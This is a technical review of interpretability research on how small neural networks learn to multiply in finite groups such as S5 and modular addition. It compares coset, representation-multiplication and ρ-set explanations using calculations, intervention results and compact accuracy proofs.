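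A July 2026 paper on alternating groups, the groups of even permutations, identifies the learned representations as Schreier coset graphs. The paper is listed on the page *Sihui Wei* at Mila, the Montreal research institute. The points of a Schreier coset graph are the cosets of a subgroup. The graph reduces to a Cayley graph when the subgroup is normal, but non-normal subgroups need the more general form.

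*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) finds related geometry in recurrent networks, which process their inputs one at a time. The coset code it describes amounts to a ρ-set made from the images of one vector. These images distinguish all the cosets of H exactly when H is the vector's stabiliser. In two of the networks, five averages formed an approximately regular simplex in four dimensions, the same arrangement as the vectors b₁ to b₅ in S5.

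### The shape of the features across networks

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the features learned by many networks trained on addition modulo 59. They took all the first-layer neurons of one frequency and treated their preactivations for each input pair as the coordinates of a point. The 3,481 points lie on a torus in four dimensions if the two centres p and q vary independently from neuron to neuron, and on a flat disc, which is a projection of the torus, if p and q are always equal.

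They used four architectures with one hidden layer: one that adds the two embeddings, one that places them side by side, and two transformers, with fixed and with learned attention. (The main text counts 703 networks in all, while the appendix gives 703 per architecture.) The side-by-side network, which most resembles the ones trained on S5, had independent centres and a torus. The other three mostly had matching centres and a disc. In the network that adds the embeddings, this follows from the design, because both inputs pass through identical weights. The two transformers had almost the same distribution of centres, although earlier work had credited them with different algorithms.

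The two shapes affect the scores differently. With independent centres spread evenly round the circle, a frequency's total score depends only on z − x − y, so the network is bi-equivariant. With equal centres, averaging over them gives the same cosine multiplied by |cos[πk(x − y)/n]|. The frequency then contributes little for some input pairs, and the network must rely on its other frequencies for those pairs. The paper's conclusion that networks learn a torus or a linear projection of one covers only modular addition.

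### Whether approximate cosets predict anything new

For a cyclic group of prime order, the case that motivated the idea, approximate cosets mostly add nothing to the description by irreps. Every function that lies in one nontrivial real irrep of such a group is a single cosine with some height and phase, so it is automatically largest on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues concede in their appendix that any sinusoid satisfies their theorem. The converse fails because a triangular bump on the rescaled circle also concentrates on neighbours but mixes several frequencies. "Single irrep" is thus the more specific description. The stabiliser criterion from *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* also supports this conclusion, because only the identity rotation fixes a nonzero vector in these irreps, so all n group elements send that vector to different images.

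In S5, by contrast, researchers learned something from the exact cosets that they had not learned from the irrep. Approximate cosets also add some information beyond the irreps. A few neurons in the modular addition networks learned cosines whose frequency is half a whole number. These cosines don't repeat after n steps, so they spread over many irreps, but they still concentrate on an approximate coset. Such neurons are rare and appear mainly in hidden layers wider than the task needs.

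Composite moduli give a better test. McCracken and colleagues first hypothesised that networks use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem whenever possible, and trained 5,000 networks on addition modulo 66. Every architecture was biased towards frequencies that give exact cosets. This counts in favour of the coset reading, because "single irrep" doesn't predict which irreps a network will learn. However, the comparison has to be made per frequency, because 23 of the 33 frequencies share a factor with 66 and would often appear by chance. Networks also tended to mix exact-coset frequencies with others, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike, which led to the approximate version.

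On dihedral groups, approximate cosets exclude some functions that lie in a single irrep, such as the character, which varies over the rotations and is zero on every reflection. The rank-one form that Wu and coworkers measured also excludes the character, and it already implies approximate cosets when the polygon has many sides. Vectors that lie exactly on mirror lines more often than chance would be stronger evidence.

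The LessWrong post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* independently tested whether networks trained on the symmetries of a 52-sided polygon contain coset information beyond the irreps. Its author trained a linear probe to predict which coset contained the product from a transformer's activations, then subtracted the accuracy obtainable from the irreps the network used. Over 105 training runs, the average difference was zero or below. In 31 fully connected networks, it was 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero. But the probes covered only the seven proper normal subgroups. None of the 52 two-element reflection subgroups is normal, so the test left out the cosets for which the two accounts are most likely to differ.

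## Whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the network multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y), which is GCR's second step. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the neurons do this, because they could recover ρ(xy) from the activations and deleting it ruined the answers. They also suspected that networks have many more standard neurons than sign neurons because larger matrices take more ReLUs to multiply. Stander and colleagues looked for the multiplication in the same kind of network and found it only for the sign irrep. Wu and colleagues objected that GCR treats the ReLU step as a black box.

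Most of the measurements are undisputed, but a network that doesn't multiply matrices might produce the same ones. For S5, a few short calculations do much to settle whether it would.

### Characters without multiplication

GCR predicts that the logit of z is proportional to χ(xyz⁻¹). Logits that resemble characters don't establish GCR, because a network that only compares cosets can produce the same logits.

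Take the 25 cosets of the form "all permutations that send i to j". Both xy and z belong to such a coset if both send i to j. The number of cosets they share is therefore the number of objects that they send to the same place, which are the objects that z⁻¹xy leaves fixed. The standard character is the number of fixed objects minus one, and it has the same value on z⁻¹xy as on its conjugate xyz⁻¹. Hence

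number of shared cosets = χ(xyz⁻¹) + 1.

| Cycle type of xyz⁻¹ | Cosets that xy and z share | Standard character |
|---|---|---|
| identity | 5 | 4 |
| one swap | 3 | 2 |
| two swaps | 1 | 0 |
| 3-cycle | 2 | 1 |
| 3-cycle and swap | 0 | −1 |
| 4-cycle | 1 | 0 |
| 5-cycle | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a network has a perfect detector for each coset, which outputs 0 if xy is in the coset and 1 if it isn't. Each detector subtracts its output from the logits of the permutations in its coset. Each permutation z is in five cosets, so its logit is minus the number of those cosets that don't contain xy. This logit equals χ(xyz⁻¹) − 4, which is GCR's logit apart from the constant.

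Stander and colleagues made a weaker form of this argument. They proved that if the permutation representation on the cosets contains only the trivial irrep and one other, a count of cosets has components in only those two. They concluded that the count should correlate with the second irrep's character. The relation is exact for S5, and it also holds for F20, where the number of shared cosets is the (2,2,1) character plus one. For other subgroups the count is a sum of several characters. For S3 × S2, for example, it is 1 plus the standard character plus the (3,2) character.

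### Reading ρ(xy) from the activations

Finding ρ(xy) in the hidden layer would not distinguish matrix multiplication from perfect coset detection, although it seems to be more direct evidence of multiplication. The marker of the coset "i goes to j" equals 1/5 + b_jᵀρ(xy)b_i, so the 25 detectors together give 25 inner products, which determine all 16 entries of ρ(xy). A linear readout could therefore recover the whole matrix even though each detector only compares cosets.

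The same is true, on average, of trained neurons, although they are not perfect detectors. The neuron for H₁ and H₅, for example, is active in ten of its 25 cells. Its average activation over all input pairs with the same product xy is 0 if xy sends 5 to 1, and 2 if it doesn't. The part of its activation that depends only on xy is therefore a coset marker, which is a constant plus an entry of ρ(xy) in suitable axes. Chughtai and colleagues isolated this part when they projected the activations onto functions of xy.

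We can also work out how this neuron's variance divides among the three matrices, and compare the result with their measurements:

| | ρ(x) | ρ(y) | ρ(xy) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ and H₅ neuron, calculated | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Standard neurons in the main network, measured | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The agreement is close for a neuron whose five values Stander and colleagues chose as an illustration. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that the remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU, but the calculation produces a remainder of almost the same size from a neuron that compares two cosets. The share of ρ(xy) can be at most 11.8% in any neuron built from the five vectors b₁, …, b₅, so its small size isn't a sign of inaccurate multiplication either.

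Deleting ρ(xy) from the activations doesn't show which explanation is correct, because both the coset circuit and the ρ-set circuit need it to identify the answer.

### The variance that characters leave unexplained

The logits do contain evidence that bears on the question, in the part that characters do not explain. The appendix of the 2023 paper lists how much of the logits' variance the characters explain in each run, with four runs for each group and architecture:

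| Groups | Network with one hidden layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| cyclic (113 and 118 elements) | 93–98% | 95–99% |
| dihedral (59 and 61 sides) | 49–57% | 41–68% |
| S5 | 39–85% | 59–73% |
| S6 | 35–64% | 45–66% |
| A5 | 44–51% | 25–63% |

Chughtai and colleagues did not count the missing variance against their account. They argued that the ρ(x) and ρ(y) left over in the hidden layer are not orthogonal to ρ(xy), so the unembedding picks some of them up. They suspected that cyclic groups do better because of some orthogonality property of the ordinary Fourier transform.

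This explanation doesn't account for the differences between runs. Two S5 networks with the same architecture both learned the sign and standard irreps, but characters explain 85% of the variance in one and 59% in the other. In a bi-equivariant network, ρ(x) also can't contribute to the logits by itself. If we fix x and z and let y run through the group, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ also runs through the whole group, so the logit averaged over y is the same for every z.

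The ρ-set formula suggests another explanation. With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), four of the ten swaps score 6, three score 4, two score 2 and one scores 0, although all ten have the same character. Their average score is 4, twice their character, and the average for every other cycle type is also twice its character. The multiple of the character that best fits the scores is therefore 2χ, which has a variance of 4. The scores themselves have a variance of 7.6, so the character explains 4/7.6, or 52.6%, of it. The remaining 47.4% arises because the score also depends on which objects a permutation moves.

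The same calculation gives 50% for each two-dimensional irrep of a large dihedral group. It gives 100% for a cyclic group, because the only functions at one frequency are a cosine and a sine. A score that peaks at the identity must be the cosine, which is half the character. The formula therefore reproduces the difference between cyclic and dihedral groups without invoking leakage.

It also makes more precise predictions for runs that used few irreps:

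| Runs | Irreps used | Predicted with one evenly spaced a | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, one transformer | standard | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| S6, one transformer | one five-dimensional irrep | 44.3% | 44.5% |
| S5, three runs | sign and standard | 58.1% | 59.1%, 59.1%, 59.3% |
| S6, two transformers | sign and the same five-dimensional irrep | 48.5% | 49.5%, 49.6% |

The S6 predictions assume that the five-dimensional irrep permutes six vectors, as the standard irrep of S6 does. Those that involve the sign also assume that the sign circuit is just strong enough to put the highest-scoring odd wrong answer and the highest-scoring even one equally far below the correct answer.

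Several runs don't fit the predictions. The main S5 network is at 84.8%, while the prediction is 58.1%, and a third S6 transformer with the sign and the five-dimensional irrep is at 65.7%. Two transformers trained on A5 used only its three-dimensional irreps and reached 63%, although a single vector a along a symmetry axis of the icosahedron would give about 33%.

Stefanou's *Irreducible representations versus cosets* (2026), a correlational study, compared the group of 104 symmetries of a 52-sided polygon with another group that has the same character table. Using every entry of ρ(xyz⁻¹) instead of only the trace explained 7.4 percentage points more of the logits' variance in the first group and 5.5 points more in the second. The difference between the groups was not significant over 27 matched pairs of runs. This result doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because a score that depends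 only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ would gain nothing from the extra entries in either group.

### When neurons of this form do multiply

The neurons of a ρ-set circuit, with weights bᵀρ(x)a, −aᵀρ(y)b′ and −bᵀρ(z)b′, can multiply matrices if the vector a varies enough from neuron to neuron. This is easiest to see with neurons that square their preactivation instead of applying a ReLU.

Let a, b and b′ be unit vectors, drawn independently and uniformly from the sphere in d dimensions. Squaring the preactivation gives two terms that involve only one input each and a cross term that involves both. The term that involves only x doesn't contain b′, so when we multiply it by the outgoing weight and average over b′, it vanishes. The term that involves only y vanishes in the same way when we average over b. The cross term contributes

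2 · bᵀρ(x)a · aᵀρ(y)b′ · bᵀρ(z)b′.

The average of aaᵀ over the sphere is the identity matrix divided by d, and the same holds for b and b′. Averaging over one vector at a time gives

- over a: (2/d) · bᵀρ(xy)b′ · bᵀρ(z)b′,
- over b′: (2/d²) · bᵀρ(xyz⁻¹)b,
- over b: (2/d³) · χ(xyz⁻¹).

This is GCR's score, since χ(xyz⁻¹) = χ(z⁻¹xy). The first average multiplies the matrices. Matrix multiplication sums over the index that the columns of the first matrix share with the rows of the second, and here the neurons with different a perform that sum.

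If a is the same in every neuron, the matrix aaᵀ stays between ρ(x) and ρ(y), and averaging over b and b′ alone gives (2/d²) · aᵀρ(yz⁻¹x)a. This still peaks at the correct answer, where yz⁻¹x is the identity, but it isn't a character. The neurons use only ρ(x)a and aᵀρ(y), which are one column of the first matrix and one row of the second in coordinates where a is an axis. For the standard irrep, they use four numbers from each matrix instead of all 16.

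The vectors b and b′ need only range over the five vectors of the standard irrep, not the whole sphere, because these five sum to zero and their matrices bbᵀ sum to the identity. With four perpendicular choices of a, 100 squaring neurons would multiply the 4 × 4 matrices exactly.

The ReLU circuit for S5 behaves similarly. Its score is a constant minus half the sum of |a_g(j) − a_j| over the five objects. If we average over all directions of a, |a_i − a_j| has the same average, m, for every pair of different positions. Each object that g moves therefore lowers the average score by m/2. Since g moves 4 − χ(g) objects, the average score is a constant plus (m/2) · χ(g), which is again GCR's score.

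A much smaller set of vectors also works. Let a run through b₁, …, b₅, and take the neuron with b = b_p, b′ = b_q and a = b_k. Let u be 1 if x sends k to p and 0 otherwise, and let v be 1 if y sends q to k and 0 otherwise. The neuron's preactivation is u − v, and for such values

ReLU(u − v) = u − uv.

The permutation x sends exactly one object k to p, so the sum over k is 1 − Σuv. The sum Σuv is the entry in row p and column q of the product of the two 5 × 5 permutation matrices. A network with 125 ReLU neurons can therefore multiply these matrices entry by entry, and the trained networks had 128. Whether a layer of this size does so depends on how a is distributed across the neurons.

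HyperCube, introduced by Huh (2025) in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, is a useful comparison because it multiplies matrices by design and has no ReLU. For a group of n elements, it stores an n × n matrix for each left input, each right input and each candidate. Each candidate's score is the trace of the product of the three matrices, divided by n. Huh trained the model on 60% of the multiplication table of S3, with a penalty favouring matrices that preserve lengths. It reached 100% accuracy on the other entries, and after a change of axes the three matrices were ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(z⁻¹).

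The representation the network learned contains every irrep as many times as the irrep's dimension. For S3, the representation's character is the sum of the trivial character, the sign character and twice the triangle character. This sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 at the identity, 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 at the rotations and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 at the reflections. Dividing by n = 6 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and every other candidate a score of 0.

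HyperCube can only multiply its matrices, so its success doesn't show that ReLU networks learn to multiply matrices. Even in HyperCube, multiplication wasn't enough for success, because without the penalty the model memorised its training entries and failed on the others.

### How a varies in trained networks

Many trained networks do not multiply matrices. In the 55 S5 networks that fitted the ρ-set account, a was nearly constant within each irrep. Their standard neurons receive one column of ρ(x) and one row of ρ(y), so the networks can't compute the full product, but they still find the right answer. The seven runs in the table of predictions above probably work the same way, although the evidence for this comes from their logits, not their weights.

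The main network of 2023 is probably an exception. Its sign character explains 26% of the logits' variance, and its standard character explains 79% of the rest. A single vector a could not produce a share as high as 79%. If the entries of a are evenly spaced, the share is 52.6%, and the best possible spacing, with gaps in the ratio 13:5:5:13, raises it only to 57.3%. Missing pairs of b and b′ would lower the share further, because they add variance that the character can't explain. So if the neurons have the ρ-set form, they must use several different vectors a.

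These vectors may lie in a plane, as they did in Wu and colleagues' networks with a varying a. If a is spread evenly around a circle in a plane where the projections of b₁, …, b₅ form a regular pentagon, the character explains 78% of the score's variance, close to the 79% in the main network. Such a network would be partway between using a single column of ρ(x) and multiplying the full matrices.

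The losses also fit this reading, since loss tends to be higher when a varies. In the 2023 tables, two S5 runs have the same irreps. The run in which characters explain 85% of the variance had a test loss of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the run in which they explain 59% had a test loss of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

The rank of the input weights is a more direct test. For the standard irrep, it should be 4 with a single a, 8 if a varies within a plane, and 16 if a varies in all four dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues reported a rank of 16 in their main network. That would mean a varies in all four dimensions, though perhaps only slightly outside a plane. But 16 is also the dimension of the space onto which they projected the weights, so it may be an upper limit rather than a measured rank. Extracting a from each neuron, as Wu and colleagues did for their own networks, would show how close the main network comes to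 multiplying matrices.

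## What interventions and accuracy guarantees establish

Because several explanations can fit the same weights and logits, researchers have also tested them more directly. Stander and colleagues altered their trained networks in ways that should either break a coset circuit or leave it working. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that can't contain a coset circuit and got similar results. They then set a stricter test, in which an explanation must be good enough to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input.

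### Interventions on the coset circuit

Stander and colleagues intervened on all 128 of their S5 networks. Each change targeted one property of the coset circuit:

- They swapped the left and right embeddings. In the coset account, one stores right cosets and the other stores left cosets, so the network should fail.
- They reversed the sign of the values from x, the values from y, or both. A coset neuron relies on two values that cancel when the product lies in its coset. The values still cancel if both change sign, but not if only one does.
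- They replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. The ReLU hides half of the cases in which the product lies outside the coset, and the absolute value reveals them, so the loss should fall.
- They added random noise to the preactivations. If zero is the threshold for coset membership, noise that pushes preactivations above zero should do more damage than noise that pushes them below it.

All of these predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful subgroups for the coset circuit. They trained for fewer steps, so their networks had a higher loss before the interventions.

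| Intervention | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Flip the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
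| Noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The first number after N is the mean of the noise and the second is its spread. The effects go in the same direction for both groups, so they can't be specific to cosets.

### Why both groups respond alike

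The absolute-value result looks the most surprising, and Stander and colleagues count it among the evidence that GCR doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues explain it with an identity:

ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2.

The t/2 part of the ReLU is linear, so on average it does not raise the correct answer's logit relative to the others. In a ρ-set circuit, its contribution to the logits is exactly zero. This contribution is proportional to the sum of cᵀρ(g)c′ · aᵀ(c − c′) over all pairs, which is zero because the vectors in a ρ-set add up to zero. Only |t|/2 is left, so replacing the ReLU with |t| doubles every logit that the neurons produce.

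Doubling the logits doubles the gap between the highest logit and each of the others, without changing which answer ranks first. When the loss is small, it is roughly the sum of e^(−gap) over the wrong answers, so doubling the gaps squares each term. If N wrong answers have the same gap and the rest contribute negligibly, a loss of L becomes L²/N. With L = 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ and N = 10, this gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, close to the measured 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Doubling the logits can therefore account, by itself, for a roughly five-million-fold drop in loss.

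In the networks trained modulo 53, accuracy also rose slightly, from 99.55% to 99.88%. Doubling can't raise accuracy, so the linear part had not cancelled completely in these networks, and removing it helped.

By the same identity, flipping both signs is harmless because it turns t into −t, which leaves |t| unchanged and affects only the linear part. This intervention and the absolute value therefore test the same property, which is compatible with GCR. For example, the 2023 sign circuit multiplies representation matrices, and replacing its ReLUs with absolute values changes its output from 2st to 4st.

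Flipping one sign doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because they all predict that the network will be confidently wrong. If the hidden layer multiplies matrices, changing ρ(x) to −ρ(x) changes the product to −ρ(xy), and the correct answer's score drops from the highest possible value, d, to the lowest, −d. In a ρ-set circuit for the standard irrep, the score becomes a constant minus half the sum of |a_g(j) + a_j|, and this score is lowest when g is the identity. For modular addition, reversing a cosine's sign shifts it by half a turn, so the peak at each frequency moves to the opposite side of the circle from the correct answer. The measured losses of about 22 and 17 are far above the 4.79 and 3.97 that equal probabilities for all answers would give.

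The embedding swap feeds each embedding to the half of the linear layer that was trained on the other one. This scrambles the input whether or not the two embeddings store different kinds of coset, so the swap can't test whether they do. A cleaner experiment would swap the combined functions w_l and w_r, so that the network computed yx instead of xy. Modulo 53, the order doesn't matter, so accuracy would not change. In S5, the two products agree for 7 in every 120 pairs, so accuracy would be about 5.8%. The accuracy measured after the embedding swap was 1%, which is close to the rate for guessing.

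The ReLU causes the asymmetry between upward and downward noise. If a neuron's preactivation is zero, adding noise with mean 1 and variance 1 produces an activation with a variance of 0.75, because most of the noise passes through the ReLU. If the mean is −1, the ReLU clips most of the noise, and the variance is only 0.07. Upward noise should therefore do more damage than downward noise in any ReLU network whose preactivations are spread around zero.

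Wu and colleagues conclude that these interventions could have provided strong evidence against the coset account but provide only weak evidence for it. That seems right. The interventions support some of the account's claims about the hidden layer, such as that the relative sign of the two inputs matters and their overall sign doesn't. But networks trained on modular addition share these properties, so the results provide little evidence about whether a neuron's values are constant on exact cosets.

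Interventions also don't measure how much an explanation simplifies the network. Jason Gross, who worked on the compact proofs discussed below, raised this problem with causal scrubbing in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). Causal scrubbing randomises the parts of a network that don't matter according to an explanation, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. The whole network, offered as an explanation of itself, passes this test perfectly even though it simplifies nothing.

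### How a compact proof works

A compact proof is a guarantee about a network's performance that takes less computation to check than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. Trying every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the true accuracy, 99.9%. A proof that used part of their explanation of the transformers took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy on average. A shorter proof took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed 70%.

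Each proof consists of a program that computes a bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that the bound holds whatever the weights are. An ordinary ablation deletes or randomises the parts that an explanation leaves out, but the proof has to assume that those parts reduce accuracy as much as they could.

Wu and colleagues use a program they call a verifier to bound a network's accuracy on group multiplication. It takes the network's weights, the group and an encoded explanation, and returns a number that must never exceed the true accuracy. A verifier that always returns 0 meets this requirement but is useless. Trying all |G|² input pairs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but takes the longest. An explanation is valuable to the extent that it lets the verifier guarantee a high accuracy in less time.

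Let f be the real network and f̃ an idealised one. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Build f̃ so that it follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input pair, find a lower bound on the margin of f̃, its score for xy minus its highest score for any other candidate.
3. For each pair, find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks, defined as the largest value of |f̃(z) − f(z)| over the wrong candidates z, plus f̃(xy) − f(xy).
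4. Return the fraction of pairs for which the bound on the margin is greater than the bound on the distance.

To see why this works, write the real network's lead over a wrong candidate z as

f(xy) − f(z) = [f̃(xy) − f̃(z)] − [f̃(xy) − f(xy)] − [f(z) − f̃(z)].

The first bracket is at least the margin, and the other two together are at most the distance. If the margin is larger than the distance, the real network must score xy above z.

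For example, the ρ-set circuit with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) and a sign circuit of strength 1 has a margin of 4. If the verifier proves that the real logits for a pair stay within a distance of 3, the pair counts towards the bound. If it can only prove a distance of at most 5, the pair does not count, even if the network answers it correctly.

The bound remains valid when the explanation is false, because the verifier doesn't rely on any of the explanation's claims about the real network. Without this requirement, an explanation could consist only of the claim that the accuracy is 100%. A bad explanation lowers the bound because it produces an idealised network that has a small margin or is far from the real network.

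### Why the proof is cheaper than trying every input

One forward pass combines m neurons for each of |G| candidates, which takes on the order of m|G| operations. Repeating it for all |G|² input pairs takes on the order of m|G|³ operations, or about 221 million for S5 with 128 neurons. Computing the margin and the distance directly would take just as long, so each needs a faster method.

Bi-equivariance makes the idealised network's margin the same for every input pair, so the verifier needs only one forward pass to compute it.

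The verifier first checks that the network it has built has this symmetry. The matrices of the irrep must permute the proposed vectors, a must be constant within each circuit, every pair (b, b′) must have the same total weight, and the sign neurons must be balanced. The verifier takes only the vectors from the explanation and checks for itself that they have the required properties.

The distance needs a different method because the real network is only approximately symmetric. For a given input pair and candidate, the error from the outgoing weights is the inner product of two 128-dimensional vectors, the neurons' activations and the errors in their outgoing weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the vectors' norms. The verifier can calculate one norm for each input pair and the other for each candidate, so it doesn't have to go through all combinations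 of x, y and z. It treats errors in the input weights similarly and adds the largest error in the output bias.

The total computation is then on the order of m|G|², or about 1.8 million operations for S5, which is 120 times fewer than trying every input. The measured speedup was only about threefold, from 2.20 seconds to 0.75 seconds. These estimates leave out constant factors, which matter a good deal for a group this small.

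The bound is pessimistic because the inequality allows for all 128 errors pushing a logit in the same direction. If their signs were random, the true error for a given candidate would typically be about 1/√128 of the bound, or roughly an eleventh.

These computation times also leave out the search for an explanation, so the 0.75 seconds covers only checking the proof. Wu and colleagues automated the steps by which they had found the ρ-sets, but the step that groups similar vectors was fragile, so they ran the process several times on each network and kept the result with the best bound. Choosing the best bound is legitimate because all of the bounds are valid.

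### Results for S5

Wu and colleagues applied the verifiers to 100 networks trained on S5. The table gives the figures from the published version of their paper:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set verifier, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set verifier, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | |
| Coset verifier | 0% | |

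Few individual networks had an accuracy bound near the average of 50.4%. The bound was near 100% for roughly half of them (at least 95% for 45 networks) and 0% for most of the others. The 55 networks that fit the ρ-set account had an average bound of 91.7%, which contributes 0.55 × 91.7% = 50.4 percentage points to the overall average, so the 45 networks that don't fit it contribute essentially nothing. These figures also imply that the ten networks that fit the account but had bounds below 95% averaged between about 54% and 77%.

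A high accuracy bound is much stronger evidence than the interventions provide. It shows that, on nearly all inputs, the network's logits are close enough to those of an exact ρ-set network that the differences can't change the answer. It also confirms that the network's accuracy doesn't depend on computing the full product of ρ(x) and ρ(y).

A replacement experiment on the 55 networks supports the same conclusion. When Wu and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with the idealised ones, the loss fell in every case, so the parts of the weights that the account leaves out were, if anything, slightly harmful.

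The bounds concern only accuracy. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, using two adaptations of the same method, but neither gave a meaningful result. A low loss is harder to guarantee because the correct answer's logit must exceed the others by a wide margin, whereas any positive margin is enough for accuracy. If the verifier can guarantee a margin of M, the loss on S5 is at most ln(1 + 119e^(−M)). A margin just above zero therefore guarantees only a loss of about 4.79, which is no better than giving all 120 elements equal probability. Guaranteeing a loss of 0.03, about what these networks achieve, would require a margin of more than 8.

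The published paper also reports useful bounds for some networks trained on S4 and A5. These bounds are less common than for S5 because more of the S4 and A5 networks don't fit the ρ-set account.

### Why the coset verifier returned zero

Wu and colleagues built an idealised network from the coset account. They assigned each neuron the largest subgroup for which the variance within cosets averaged less than 1% of the total, replaced the neuron's input values with their averages over the cosets, and adjusted its outgoing weights to meet the account's requirements. The idealised network's margins were above zero but much smaller than the bounds on its distance from the original network. For one example network, the ρ-set verifier guaranteed 100% accuracy and the coset verifier guaranteed 0%.

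The coset account leaves out the output bias, which alone was large enough in the trained networks to make the bound useless. Wu and colleagues then trained networks without a bias to test the account more fairly, but the verifier still returned no useful bound.

This doesn't show that the coset account is false. For each coset, the verifier computes the weakest response that the coset's neurons give to any product outside it. In the 25-neuron ρ-set circuit, each coset has only one neuron, which doesn't respond to some of these products, so the weakest response is zero, and so is the margin. The verifier would therefore return 0% for a circuit that always gives the right answer and whose neurons are perfectly constant on cosets.

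Wu and colleagues similarly warn that a useless bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for it. Turning an explanation in words into a verifier is an informal step, and they allow that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been stronger than necessary. They don't describe a verifier for GCR, which doesn't specify the neurons' weights and so doesn't determine an idealised network.

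Wu and colleagues tried to prove accuracy bounds for some of their own networks and failed, which led them to discover how those networks depart from the ρ-set account.

### Later work on compact proofs

In the conversation with Filan, Gross divided the group proof into two tasks. The first is to show that a network with the idealised weights multiplies correctly, which takes most of the insight and depends on the group's symmetry. The second is to bound how far the real weights are from the ideal ones. This is tedious, but the techniques developed for the largest-of-four transformers worked unchanged for group multiplication and modular addition.

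By this standard, modular addition is still only partly explained. Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one box under the curve. Gross told Filan that the resulting bounds are not very tight because the team doesn't understand why the network's choice of boxes gives such a good approximation. The S5 networks with missing pairs may approximate a sum in a similar way, and could pose the same problem.

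*Evaluating Explanations* and other later papers treat compact proofs as a general method for judging explanations.

 

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that accuracy guarantees test whether an explanation is both accurate and simple, since a false explanation loosens the bound and a complicated one lengthens the proof. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides a different guarantee for vision networks, certifying that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, whether or not their outputs are correct.

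Compact proofs have been difficult to extend to larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) attributes this mainly to the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes activations in many layers with one shared set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model, because the errors grow too large as they pass from layer to layer.

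## Why training drives each neuron to a single representation

A network can multiply correctly without confining each neuron to one irrep. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that adds every pair of numbers correctly while its neurons mix many frequencies. Trained networks don't mix frequencies this way, so the reason has to lie in training. Most theorems on the subject replace the ReLU with squaring, which combines the two inputs in a single product term.

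### The largest margin for weights of a given size

A network's margin is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over the best wrong answer on any input pair. Doubling every weight of a squaring network multiplies its margin by eight, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Morwani and colleagues measure this size with the L₂,₃ norm, (Σ r³)^(1/3), where r is the length of the vector containing all of one neuron's weights. They then ask which networks with a norm of at most 1 have the largest margin.

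An earlier theorem by Wei and coworkers connects this problem to training. Suppose the training loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the norm. If we rescale the networks that minimise this loss to norm 1, their margins approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

The result for groups has three conditions:

- All the irreps of the group are real.
- The hidden layer has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons, where the sum runs over the nontrivial irreps. For S5 this is 1,190.
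- The sum Σ d^(3/2) χ(g) over the nontrivial irreps is negative for every g other than the identity.

The third condition holds for the symmetric groups up to S5, though only just. For the 5-cycles in S5, the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.7, or about −0.3.

Under these conditions the largest margin is 2/(3√(3|G|) · Σ d^(5/2)), which is about 0.00013 for S5. In every network that reaches this margin, each neuron's three functions all lie in one nontrivial irrep, and every nontrivial irrep has at least one neuron.

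Modular addition shows why a neuron contributes less when it mixes irreps. A neuron's contribution to the correct answer's lead, averaged over the whole addition table, is a sum over frequencies. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, one from each set of weights. If a neuron splits its squared length equally between two frequencies instead of using one, each amplitude falls to 1/√2 of its single-frequency value, and each product falls to about 0.35 of its single-frequency value. The two products add up to about 0.71 of what one frequency would give.

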